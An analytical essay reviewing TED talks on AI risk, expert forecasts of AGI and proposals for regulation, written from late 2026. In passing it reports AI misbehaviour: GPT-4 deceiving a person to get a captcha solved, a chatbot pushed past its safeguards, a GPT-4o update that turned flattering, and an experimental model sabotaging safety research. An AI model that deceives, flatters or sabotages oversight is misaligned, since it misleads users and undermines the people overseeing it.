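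Booch misstated Bostrom's argument when he told the audience that Bostrom expected AI systems to become so hungry for information that they would eventually discover goals contrary to human needs. In Bostrom's examples, the machine does harm by pursuing the goal people gave it, not one it discovered. But Booch did answer Bostrom's claims that a machine's goals could easily be wrong and that people couldn't count on keeping control of it.

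On goals, Booch said that engineers teach these systems instead of programming them. He would teach one to recognise flowers by showing it thousands of flowers he liked, and he would teach a legal assistant a sense of mercy and justice along with the law, so the machine would pick up some of its teachers' values. This was a good reply to the idea that somebody has to write down everything people care about, and language models have since learned a great deal about human values from examples. But a machine can learn what people value without sharing those values. When Booch went through the abilities such an AI would need, he said "yes" to conversation and planning, but he said only "This we must learn how to do" about an ethical foundation.

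Booch said that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He argued that HAL could threaten its crew only because it controlled the whole ship, so a superintelligence would have to control the whole world to pose a similar threat, and nobody was building AI to control the weather or the tides. He added that it would have to compete with human economies for resources, and that people could always unplug it. He didn't respond to the reasons Bostrom had already given for doubting that people could switch it off. Competition for resources isn't reassuring either, since it is one of the reasons to expect a conflict.

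Booch's distinction still partly holds. A machine that knows how to run a power grid can't run it until somebody connects it, and people can choose whether to do so. But his Mars mission shows why they might. The crew would be safer with a computer that can act at once, so the designers would give it control of the ship. By 2026 companies had connected AI agents to email accounts, payment systems and their own software for much the same reason.

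He wasn't afraid of a lone criminal with a dangerous AI, because training one takes far more money than an individual has. That is still true of the most powerful models, but once a company has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing.

Booch called worrying about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from the social problems that computing was bringing, such as a falling need for human labour. He gave no example of anyone it had harmed.

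### Wet clothes and a dead Elon Musk

At TED2023 there were plenty of examples. Choi, in *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, showed the audience three questions that defeated GPT-4, a model that could pass the bar exam:

- Five pieces of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun. How long do 30 take? GPT-4 answered 30 hours, as if they had to dry one after another.
- How do you measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug? GPT-4 gave a long procedure for pouring water between them, when you only have to fill the smaller one.
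- Would you get a flat tyre from cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass? GPT-4 thought it highly likely.

Choi compared common sense to dark matter, because people rarely write it down but it affects everything they do write. She said the field had for decades considered it nearly impossible to give AI common sense, and that people had discouraged her team from starting work on it several years earlier. By the time of her talk, people were telling her not to bother because ChatGPT had almost solved the problem. She thought it was still a moonshot, and said that nobody reaches the Moon by making the world's tallest building an inch taller at a time.

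She explained Bostrom's paperclip machine in the same way. In her account, it kills people because it lacks a basic understanding of human values, and a rule against killing people wouldn't help because the machine might kill all the trees instead. She was describing the Midas problem but giving it a different cause. Bostrom's machine, however, could have plenty of common sense and still kill people to make paperclips.

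Anderson pointed out that recent progress hadn't felt like an inch at a time. Choi agreed that larger models learn more, but said nobody knew whether size alone would be enough. Whatever the answer, she also objected that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, which gives them a great deal of power and leaves outside researchers unable to inspect the models properly. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case at TED AI. According to Dücker, he wanted open-source projects to challenge the leading companies as Wikipedia had challenged *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

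Marcus worried about how convincing the mistakes were. One system falsely reported that Elon Musk had died in a car crash in March 2018. It had combined fragments of real news, since somebody had died in a Tesla that year and Musk runs Tesla. In the GZERO Media interview *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, he said that a system able to analyse the world, instead of only predicting the next word, would have noticed that Musk "tweets every day". ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about a real professor and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist.

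Marcus expected people to produce falsehoods like these on purpose, to influence elections. A friend of his took ten minutes to get a chatbot past its safeguards and have it write a story about TED conspiring with aliens. People could also use models with no safeguards. He mentioned that AI might help design chemical weapons, and that GPT-4 had persuaded a human to solve a captcha for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. He thought that within months scammers might be able to deceive millions of people at once with AutoGPT, software that lets one AI direct another.

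Besides an international agency to regulate AI, Marcus wanted a different kind of AI. Neural networks learn well from data, but he argued that they store statistics about words rather than the facts people need. For example, when somebody asked a chatbot what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would be, it gave a long, evasive answer. Symbolic AI, the older approach, uses explicit facts and rules. It reasons more reliably, but engineers have to build much of it by hand. Marcus compared the two approaches to the fast intuition and slow reasoning described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He thought trustworthy AI would need both approaches, but admitted that he didn't know how to combine them.

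Others at the conference were more worried about war. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) reports that Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, compared AI to the atomic bomb and urged technology companies to work with the American government.

### Counting the damage

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, began her 2023 talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, with an email from a stranger who said her work would end humanity. She said that nobody knows what will happen in ten or twenty years, but that AI was already doing measurable harm.

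By her own measurements, training BLOOM, an open language model that a thousand researchers built, used as much energy as 30 homes do in a year and emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. She said models like GPT-3 emitted 20 times as much carbon dioxide, or about 500 tonnes. She also found that a large language model emitted 14 times as much carbon as a smaller, more efficient model doing the same task.

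She also gave examples involving particular people. The artist Karla Ortiz found her work in LAION-5B, an enormous set of images and text for training AI, and she and two other artists used this as evidence in a lawsuit against AI companies. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking because face-recognition software had wrongly identified her. Luccioni had also built a tool for comparing how image generators draw 150 professions. The generators overwhelmingly drew white men, and they almost always drew lawyers and chief executives as men.

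Like Booch, Luccioni called existential risk a distraction, but she gave examples of the present harms she thought it distracted from. Her examples show that those harms are real, but they don't make a later catastrophe any less likely, so her argument works only if the two worries compete for attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. That is good evidence about public opinion, though the two worries could still compete for legislators' time or researchers' funding.

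### Learning from use

Brockman accepted that AI could become dangerous but thought that hiding it from the public was more dangerous. When Anderson asked why something terrible wouldn't emerge as models grew, Brockman answered that OpenAI released its models step by step so that people could see them in action before they became very powerful. He also argued that developers should learn to supervise each harder kind of task before moving on, since checking the summary of a book, which requires reading the book, is harder than checking a sum. A post on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, *跟TED演讲学英文:The inside story of ChatGPT‘s astonishing potential by Greg Brockman*, has the full transcript.

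The alternative was to build something very powerful in secret, work out how to make it safe and then switch it on, which Brockman found terrifying. He also doubted that waiting would help. He would rather have a Pandora's box 500 years away than five, but chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Whoever eventually combined them would suddenly have a very powerful system, and nobody would have had time to adjust.

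Brockman gave two modest examples. GPT-4 had accepted students' wrong sums until Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, spent 20 hours giving it feedback. OpenAI had feared that people would mainly misuse GPT-3 for political misinformation, but the most common misuse was spam about Viagra. This is a reason to study how people actually use a model, though spammers' use of a weak model is little evidence of how they will use a better one.

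Brockman also gave an analogy that shows how feedback can fail. If you ask a child to tidy a room and inspect only the floor, you may be teaching the child to stuff all the toys in the closet. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings helped make the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Public use did expose the problem quickly, as Brockman would have expected.

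Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledged at the 2024 conference that ChatGPT had put competitive pressure on Google to release generative AI.

Ng, who opened TED AI in October 2023, thought the world needed much more AI. In the transcript in CSDN's *TED英文文稿* (2024), he calls its flaws "engineering problems to be solved". For example, a newly trained model asked to fill in who "was a CEO" tends to choose "man". Ng's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a second model imitating people's scores of the first model's answers to keep the cost down.

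On jobs, Ng recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that AI could replace radiologists within five years. Seven years later, it was nowhere near doing so. Reading X-rays had proved harder than it looked, and radiologists also take patients' histories and plan their treatment.

Ng said he didn't see how AI could wipe out humanity. He had asked some of the smartest people he knew in AI about the risk. Some feared that somebody would use AI to make a biological weapon, and others that AI would inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments vague. He said he couldn't prove that superintelligence would be safe, but people have long controlled companies and states far more powerful than any individual. He added that aeroplanes once killed many people, and engineers learned from the crashes.

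Ng was right to ask for details, and Yudkowsky's comparison with an air conditioner in the 11th century doesn't supply them. But the two disagree about whether an AI disaster, like a plane crash, would leave investigators alive to find the cause. *Bengio, Too, Is Anxious About AI*, in a newsletter from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, compared the fear of AI with old panics about cars and lifts, but granted that prominent scientists shared this one. Topol, in *The TED AI Conference*, regretted that Ng and Tegmark had given separate talks instead of debating each other.

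### Marcus's review and the view from 2026

In April 2024, on the day the next TED conference opened, Marcus reviewed how well the 2023 talks had held up. He divided the speakers into optimists, a pessimist (Yudkowsky) and two realists (Choi and himself), and concluded that the realists had done best. But he was judging his own talk, and a year was too short to test Yudkowsky's prediction, which had no date. Several of Marcus's verdicts were fair at the time but are now out of date.

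| Subject at TED2023 | Marcus's verdict in April 2024 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's images | Very buggy, even with the alphabet | Image generators usually spell correctly |
| Choi on unreliable language models | Still unreliable | Leading models solve her three puzzles but still invent facts |
| Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor | Held back by errors in basic mathematics | Models make far fewer such errors |
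| Humane's AI pin, a wearable assistant | Didn't work well | Humane stopped selling it in February 2025 |
| Voice cloning | People had used it for mischief | Criminals use it widely for fraud |

Larger models account for only part of the progress on puzzles like Choi's. Much of it came from training models to reason at length before answering, a method that spread after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Choi was right that making models larger might not be enough, but this kind of common sense took much less time to achieve than her moonshot comparison suggested.

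Developers have also found ways to combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, as Marcus wanted. Brockman demonstrated one at TED2023, when ChatGPT wrote and ran Python code to analyse a spreadsheet. In the computer-checked proofs of 2026, a language model writes the proof and a symbolic program checks it. But the neural network still does most of the reasoning, a job Marcus intended for the symbolic part.

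AI systems still make up facts. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court cases in which people had relied on such material. These errors do more damage when a system is usually right, because people stop checking.

Marcus's warnings about misuse have mostly held up, but the worst misuse has been outside elections. In January 2024, phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Fraudsters had more success with AI. An employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks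 on about thirty organisations. This is close to what Marcus had feared from AutoGPT.

The harms on Luccioni's list have grown too, although companies now disclose more about them. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini models uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy, about as much as nine seconds of television. But the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to more than double between 2024 and 2030, largely because of AI. On copyright, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for having downloaded pirated copies of their books.

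Radiologists are still in demand, as Ng expected, but his optimism about jobs looks less justified for people starting their careers. Stanford economists found in 2025 that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Choi's worry about a few powerful companies is less pressing in one respect, because researchers can now download and examine strong models from companies such as DeepSeek, but training the most powerful models still costs more than any university can afford.

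Marcus's verdict on Yudkowsky has aged worst. He wrote that the world was no closer to a machine with "the wherewithal or the motivation" to annihilate humanity than it had been a year earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, the danger Ng had found too vague. Motivation is harder to judge, but the cheating model in Anthropic's experiment later that year tried to sabotage safety research.

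## How soon: timelines and urgency

Like Yudkowsky, most of the speakers made no forecast with a specific date. The clearest forecast came from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who said at TED AI that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

| Speaker | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | AI can do almost any job as well as an adult human | Even odds by 2040 or 2050, according to experts |
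| Harris, 2016 | People build superintelligence | Eventually, and even 50 years would be a short time to prepare |
| Russell, 2017 | Machines have read everything people have written | Very soon after they learn to read with understanding |
| Russell, 2017 | A far more capable version of Siri | Possibly within a few years |
| Yudkowsky, April 2023 | A company builds something smarter than humanity | After zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer |
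| Tegmark, October 2023 | Machines outsmart people | Two or three years |
| Legg, October 2023 | AGI | Even odds by 2028 |

### The dates they gave

Bostrom took his dates from a survey and didn't endorse them. According to the subtitles on Amara, he said that human-level AI could come much later or sooner and that "nobody really knows". He himself predicted only that scientists may learn to build powerful AI this century.

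Haas (2015), in a post for the Future of Life Institute, reported that Bostrom expected superintelligence by 2040 or 2050, but the survey's dates were for human-level machines. The mistake is easy to make because Bostrom also said that AI would pass the cleverest humans moments after it reached the level of the village idiot.

Harris was answering researchers who said not to worry about superintelligence because it was 50 or 100 years away. One of them had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a line usually credited to Andrew Ng. Harris called this reasoning "a total non sequitur". He showed a slide of 50 years in months and pointed out how much of that time the iPhone had existed (about nine years) and *The Simpsons* had been on television (about 26). He also borrowed Russell's analogy that if aliens told us they would arrive in 50 years, people would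 feel more urgency than they do about AI.

Russell gave no date for superintelligence in his talk. Noriko Arai had told the same conference that machines couldn't yet read with understanding. Russell replied that they would, and that "very soon afterwards" they would have read everything people had ever written. He didn't expect a very quick solution to the problem of predicting human preferences, but he wanted one long before superintelligence arrived.

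Yudkowsky gave his timeline in discoveries instead of years, and called it a "wild guess". If no more discoveries were needed, companies would only have to make their existing systems bigger.

Tegmark's estimate changed most between talks. In his 2018 talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he said most AI researchers expected AGI within decades. He pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as rising water, with AGI arriving when the water covered everything. When he showed the landscape again in 2023, much more of it was under water, and he said estimates had fallen from decades to perhaps a few years. Topol, who was in the audience, noted that there were two or three years "before we get outsmarted". TED, in its description of the 2023 talk, predicts "creepily superintelligent AI" within a few years.

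Tegmark was repeating what industry leaders were predicting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a similar prediction that year, but about a lower standard, which a machine could meet without outsmarting anybody. The discussion under *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him as saying that in two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to somebody who talked to it for an hour.

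Legg had held his view for much longer. In *The transformative potential of AGI*, Legg and Anderson (2023) discussed on stage when AGI might come and how to build it safely. According to Topol, Legg first published his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in a 2009 blog post, and still stood by it. Legg said he would slow things down if he had a magic wand, but that he didn't have one.

### The survey behind Bostrom's dates

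For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the years by which each expert saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, assuming no disaster interrupted science. They defined this as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a slightly lower bar than the "almost any job" of Bostrom's talk. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30 years, after such AI first existed.

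The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
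| 100 of the most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Bostrom's "2040 or 2050" accurately summarises the middle column, but the earlier date depends heavily on one group's answers. People at the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the idea that researchers should return to building general intelligence. About two thirds of all replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The most-cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion, but only 29 of them answered.

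People could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. For the 90% question, 28 people ticked it, so the dates in that column are somewhat earlier than respondents as a whole believed. Leaving those answers out made little difference to the 50% question, where only seven people ticked "never".

The last two columns conflict with Bostrom's image of a train rushing through Humanville Station. The typical respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, and the most-cited authors gave 5%. Bostrom told his TED audience the survey's date for human-level AI but left out these estimates.

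Forecasts also depend heavily on who is asked. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. That same year, Legg published his forecast of 2028, a much earlier date than even this group gave.

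### Did researchers change their minds too?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Katja Grace began in 2016 by sending unsolicited emails to the world's leading AI scientists. She asked when AI would fold laundry, write school essays and win at *Angry Birds*, and whether it would kill everyone. She received 352 replies.

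| Survey | Replies | Even odds that AI can do every task | Even odds that AI can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. The groups surveyed differed somewhat, because AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023, but a shift that large probably reflects real changes of mind.

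Researchers' forecasts had earlier moved the other way. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports on a 2019 survey that went back to some of the people who had answered in 2016. The year by which they collectively saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. This comparison is useful because it follows the same people, who came to expect AGI later during the two years after Russell's talk, while the first GPT models were appearing.

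Researchers also shortened their timelines in 2023, but these remained much longer than the TED speakers'. The main 2023 survey ran from 15 to 24 October, so it was open on the day Tegmark spoke. He talked about two or three years, while the researchers' combined answer was 24 years.

Neither number deserves much trust. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, yet the researchers' forecast for occupations was 69 years later than their forecast for tasks. Müller and Bostrom had warned that forecasts tend to put advanced AI about 25 years away, whenever they are made. Their own survey put it 27 years away, and the 2023 survey's forecast was even closer to 25.

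Researchers' knowledge of current AI can also be out of date. According to the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, experts surveyed in 2023 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until 2025, even though it probably already could.

Amateur and professional forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, reacted faster. In October 2022 they expected "weak" AGI around 2028 and a stronger version, which must do things like assemble a model car from instructions, around 2040. By early 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* reported that the dates had moved up to about 2025 and 2033. "The Metaculus date for AGI" can mean either of these two dates, which were then eight years apart.

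The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were still far more cautious than the heads of AI companies, and they disagreed widely with each other. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

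### Two reasons to hurry

Speakers in both 2015 to 2017 and 2023 said that people should act soon, but for different reasons. There is trouble if superintelligence arrives before people have had enough time to prepare for it.

Bostrom and Harris argued that making AI safe might take a very long time. Bostrom described safety as an extra challenge on top of the already hard one of building a superintelligence, and he worried that somebody would build one without having solved safety. Harris said twice in a row that we have "no idea how long it will take us" to create safe conditions. In 2023 Tegmark and others argued that there was little time left before superintelligence arrived.

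An invented example shows how a bad forecast affects the two arguments. Suppose preparation could take anything from 10 to 60 years, with every length equally likely. The table gives the chance of being too late.

| Superintelligence arrives in | If people start now | If people start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0% | 0% |
| 50 years | 20% | 40% |
| 25 years | 70% | 90% |
| 5 years | 100% | 100% |

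The first wave's argument for starting now can hold even if its forecast is wrong by decades. Someone who expects superintelligence in 25 years should start now, and if it takes 50, starting now was still right, because a ten-year delay would have doubled the risk. An argument that rests only on superintelligence being five years away fails if five years pass without it.

Harris went too far when he called the time scale irrelevant. In this example, waiting a decade does no harm with 100 years to go, and a message from aliens who would arrive in 50,000 years would worry nobody. His argument works only if T is short compared with how long preparation might take, but it doesn't require anyone to know T precisely.

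Research that starts early may also not fit the AI that eventually gets built. Bostrom admitted that some parts of the control problem may have to wait until engineers know how the machine will work. Much of the early research assumed an AI with an explicitly written goal, but developers later built language models. This weakens the case for doing all the work decades ahead, but not for starting on the parts that don't depend on the design.

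If superintelligence is near, as in the bottom row, the research won't be finished in time no matter when people start. Only much faster preparation or a delay in superintelligence would help. So a speaker who expects superintelligence in five years has less reason than Bostrom to ask for a long research programme, and more reason to ask for a delay.

Yudkowsky only partly fits the second wave on timelines. He had started work two decades earlier to avoid a rush, which is the first wave's argument. In 2023 he added that a six-month moratorium wouldn't be nearly enough to catch up. He thought preparation would take so long that superintelligent AI would come too soon even if it were fairly distant.

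People who warn of a nearby danger can protect their credibility by giving a probability. Even a 10% chance of catastrophe within three years would be a good reason to act, and three years without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the warning was foolish. Legg gave a probability at TED AI, but the "two or three years" that Topol wrote down had none. Audiences are likely to remember a timeline without a probability as a deadline, and to take the next warning less seriously once that deadline passes.

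### The forecasts in December 2026

Nobody can judge whether Harris was right about timing, because he gave no date of his own. Yudkowsky's forecast is almost as hard to judge. It would be proved wrong only if a third breakthrough the size of the transformer arrived without superintelligence, and people would have to agree that all three counted. Training models to reason at length, for example, could reasonably count as one such breakthrough or as a clever use of transformers.

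Russell expected machines to understand what they read and then to read everything, but this happened in the reverse order. Developers first trained models on a large share of everything people have written, and whatever understanding the models have came from that training. The better Siri he predicted took longer than "a few years" suggests, since assistants that could send email and buy things on a user's behalf became common only in 2025 and 2026.

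It is too early to judge the median estimates of Bostrom's experts, 2040 or 2050. They gave a 90% chance that no machine would be able to do most professions by 2022, and none could. That is still true in December 2026, partly because so many jobs involve manual work. But AI has improved at mental work much faster than a median of 2040 would suggest.

The best measurements of this come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In his 2025 TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI and a Safer Path*, Bengio said that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. It was about an hour in March of that year, and at Bengio's rate it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026.

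In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with earlier figures. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

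These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse on messier work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the share in March, but a machine smarter than its makers would be expected to complete more.

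Taken strictly, the forecast in Tegmark's talk was wrong. The three years ran out in October 2026. By then AI could write mathematical proofs far too long for anyone to read, but people still ran the AI companies and checked much of the work, and machines had not taken control of anything that people couldn't take back. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, the same timeline Tegmark had given three years earlier.

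Recent forecasting results do not support the sceptics' view of the pace. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. By September the best score was 94%.

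Todd's evidence is about benchmarks, revenue and other things that people can count within 18 months. Somebody could forecast all of those well and still be wrong about AGI if the last few abilities turn out to be the hardest. Still, the evidence suggests that Tegmark's industry sources were more accurate than the researchers answering the AI Impacts survey that week.

Legg's deadline is still to come, but he has clarified his forecast since TED AI. According to Topol, he defined AGI there as a system that can do "all the cognitive tasks that people can do". In a later interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he distinguished two levels. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can also match exceptional achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, and Legg expected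 it three to six years after minimal AGI. He may have meant minimal AGI at TED, but if he meant full AGI, he has since postponed that date to the 2030s.

Shane Legg's confidence in minimal AGI has grown. Digg reported in November 2026 that he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, a figure he called provisional (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

METR's trend gives a rough idea of what might happen by then. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the number of months until the time horizon reaches H hours is:

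3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(H / 27)

If the trend continues, models would be able to do programming tasks that take a person a working month (about 170 hours) by about September 2027, and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028, some months after Legg's deadline. But the trend could slow down or speed up, and a model that can do a month of programming might still fail at something most people find easy, which would rule out even minimal AGI.

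One outcome can't show that a 65% forecast was right or wrong. Forecasters usually score a forecast like this by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. Legg will score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't. The even odds he gave at TED AI would have scored 0.25 either way.

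## What should be done: research, regulation or a halt

The speakers from 2015 to 2017 asked researchers to do extra work while AI development continued. In 2023, Marcus and Tegmark asked companies to accept legal limits on what they could release or build, and Yudkowsky asked governments to stop the largest training runs worldwide.

| Speaker | Remedy | Who must act | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
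| Bostrom, 2015 | Solve the control problem in advance | Researchers | Time they could spend on other work |
| Harris, 2016 | Something like a Manhattan Project on safety | Governments and scientists | Public money, and perhaps an advantage over rivals |
| Russell, 2017 | Redefine what AI researchers try to build | AI researchers | The standard design, with its fixed objectives |
| Marcus, 2023 | An international agency, and safety cases before release | Governments and companies | The freedom to release a model at will |
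| Tegmark, 2023 | Pause the race to superintelligence | Companies and governments | Superintelligence, until somebody can show that it is safe |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Ban large training runs worldwide | Governments | More powerful AI of any kind, and some control over their own data centres |

### Research while the building continues

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to escape from any box people put it in, so he wanted it to share human values, which would keep it safe even after it escaped. He called it "a task beyond hopeless" to write code that spelled out everything people care about. He proposed instead that the AI use its intelligence to learn what people value, and that its designers give it a motive to act on what it learned. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could work this out.

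Harris admitted that he had no solution beyond getting more people to think about the problem. He suggested something like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. His version would study how to avoid an arms race and how to align a superintelligence, but it wouldn't build one, because he thought people would do that anyway. The scale is the useful part of the comparison. The original is a strange model for avoiding an arms race, since the United States began it for fear that Germany would get a bomb first, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

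Harris also gave a good reason to doubt that research alone would be enough. Some people expected machines to share human values because engineers would connect them to human brains. Harris replied that building a superintelligence is probably easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to connect it to brains, and that companies and governments in a race will do the easier thing first. The same reasoning counts against Bostrom's plan, because Bostrom said that safety was an extra challenge, and in a race the unsafe version is likely to come first.

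People could avoid this by slowing the race, or by finding a design that is both safer and more useful, so that nobody loses by choosing it. Russell hoped for such a design when he proposed machines that are unsure what people want. The only other response he could see was to "stop doing AI". He rejected that in one sentence, citing AI's benefits and his own job as an AI researcher, which is a motive rather than an argument.

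### Marcus's agency and Tegmark's licences

Marcus doubted that commercial incentives would produce trustworthy AI, so he wanted somebody outside the companies to check it. He and Reuel proposed a global, neutral, non-profit agency in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in *The Economist* to coincide with his talk. The agency would have support from governments, large technology companies, universities and others. It would do research as well as governance, because Marcus thought people still lacked the tools to deal with problems such as mass-produced misinformation. He repeats the proposal's wording in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*.

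Before releasing a model widely, a company would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough to use. Marcus compared this to drug trials, in which a company tests a medicine on a few people before testing it on larger groups.

He cited nuclear power as a precedent for the agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, sends inspectors to measure uranium and plutonium. An AI agency would have a harder job, because nobody can measure in advance how much misinformation a model will spread.

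Marcus didn't know whether the United Nations, national governments or philanthropists would set up the international agency. He thought it could start as voluntary, though that might not be enough in the long run. In slides on the website of the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, he also proposes an agency in each country, approval like that for new medicines, and government-backed audits after release. The slides describe a good future in which the international agency begins in 2023 and a bleak one in which people argue about which AI risks to address and nothing happens.

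By April 2024, Marcus was pleased with the progress at the UN and the Council of Europe. The Council opened an AI treaty for signature that September, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Neither the treaty nor the panel can keep a model off the market. Marcus had told the TED audience that 91% of people in a survey agreed that AI should be carefully managed, but people give up nothing by agreeing with that. An effective agency would sometimes have to block a product that people wanted.

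The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a drug harms nobody until somebody takes it, while a powerful AI could do damage inside the company that made it, before any release. A safety case for release wouldn't cover the "first critical try" that Yudkowsky describes if that happened in the laboratory.

Tegmark also wanted limits on development. At TED AI, he asked for a pause in the race to superintelligence but wanted people to keep using and improving other AI. He compared the danger to the myth of Icarus, whose wings worked until he flew too close to the sun. A week later, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) turned this proposal into rules for Congress to consider.

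Under those rules, a highly capable general-purpose system would need an independent audit and a licence before anyone could use it. So would a narrower system with a dangerous job, such as running critical infrastructure. The developer would have to prove the system was suitable. Nobody could get a licence to develop "uncontrollable" AI, by which Tegmark meant superintelligence, until people were certain the safeguards were adequate. Companies would also register large training runs and large purchases of computing power, and would be liable for harm their general-purpose systems caused.

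Tegmark argued that such rules would protect the industry from itself. He wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The hardest part would be deciding which systems are uncontrollable. Tegmark defined superintelligence as uncontrollable, but Bostrom and Russell both hoped people could build a safe version. A regulator would also have to classify a model before anyone trained it. The size of a training run is easy to measure in advance, but it only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do.

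### Yudkowsky's ban

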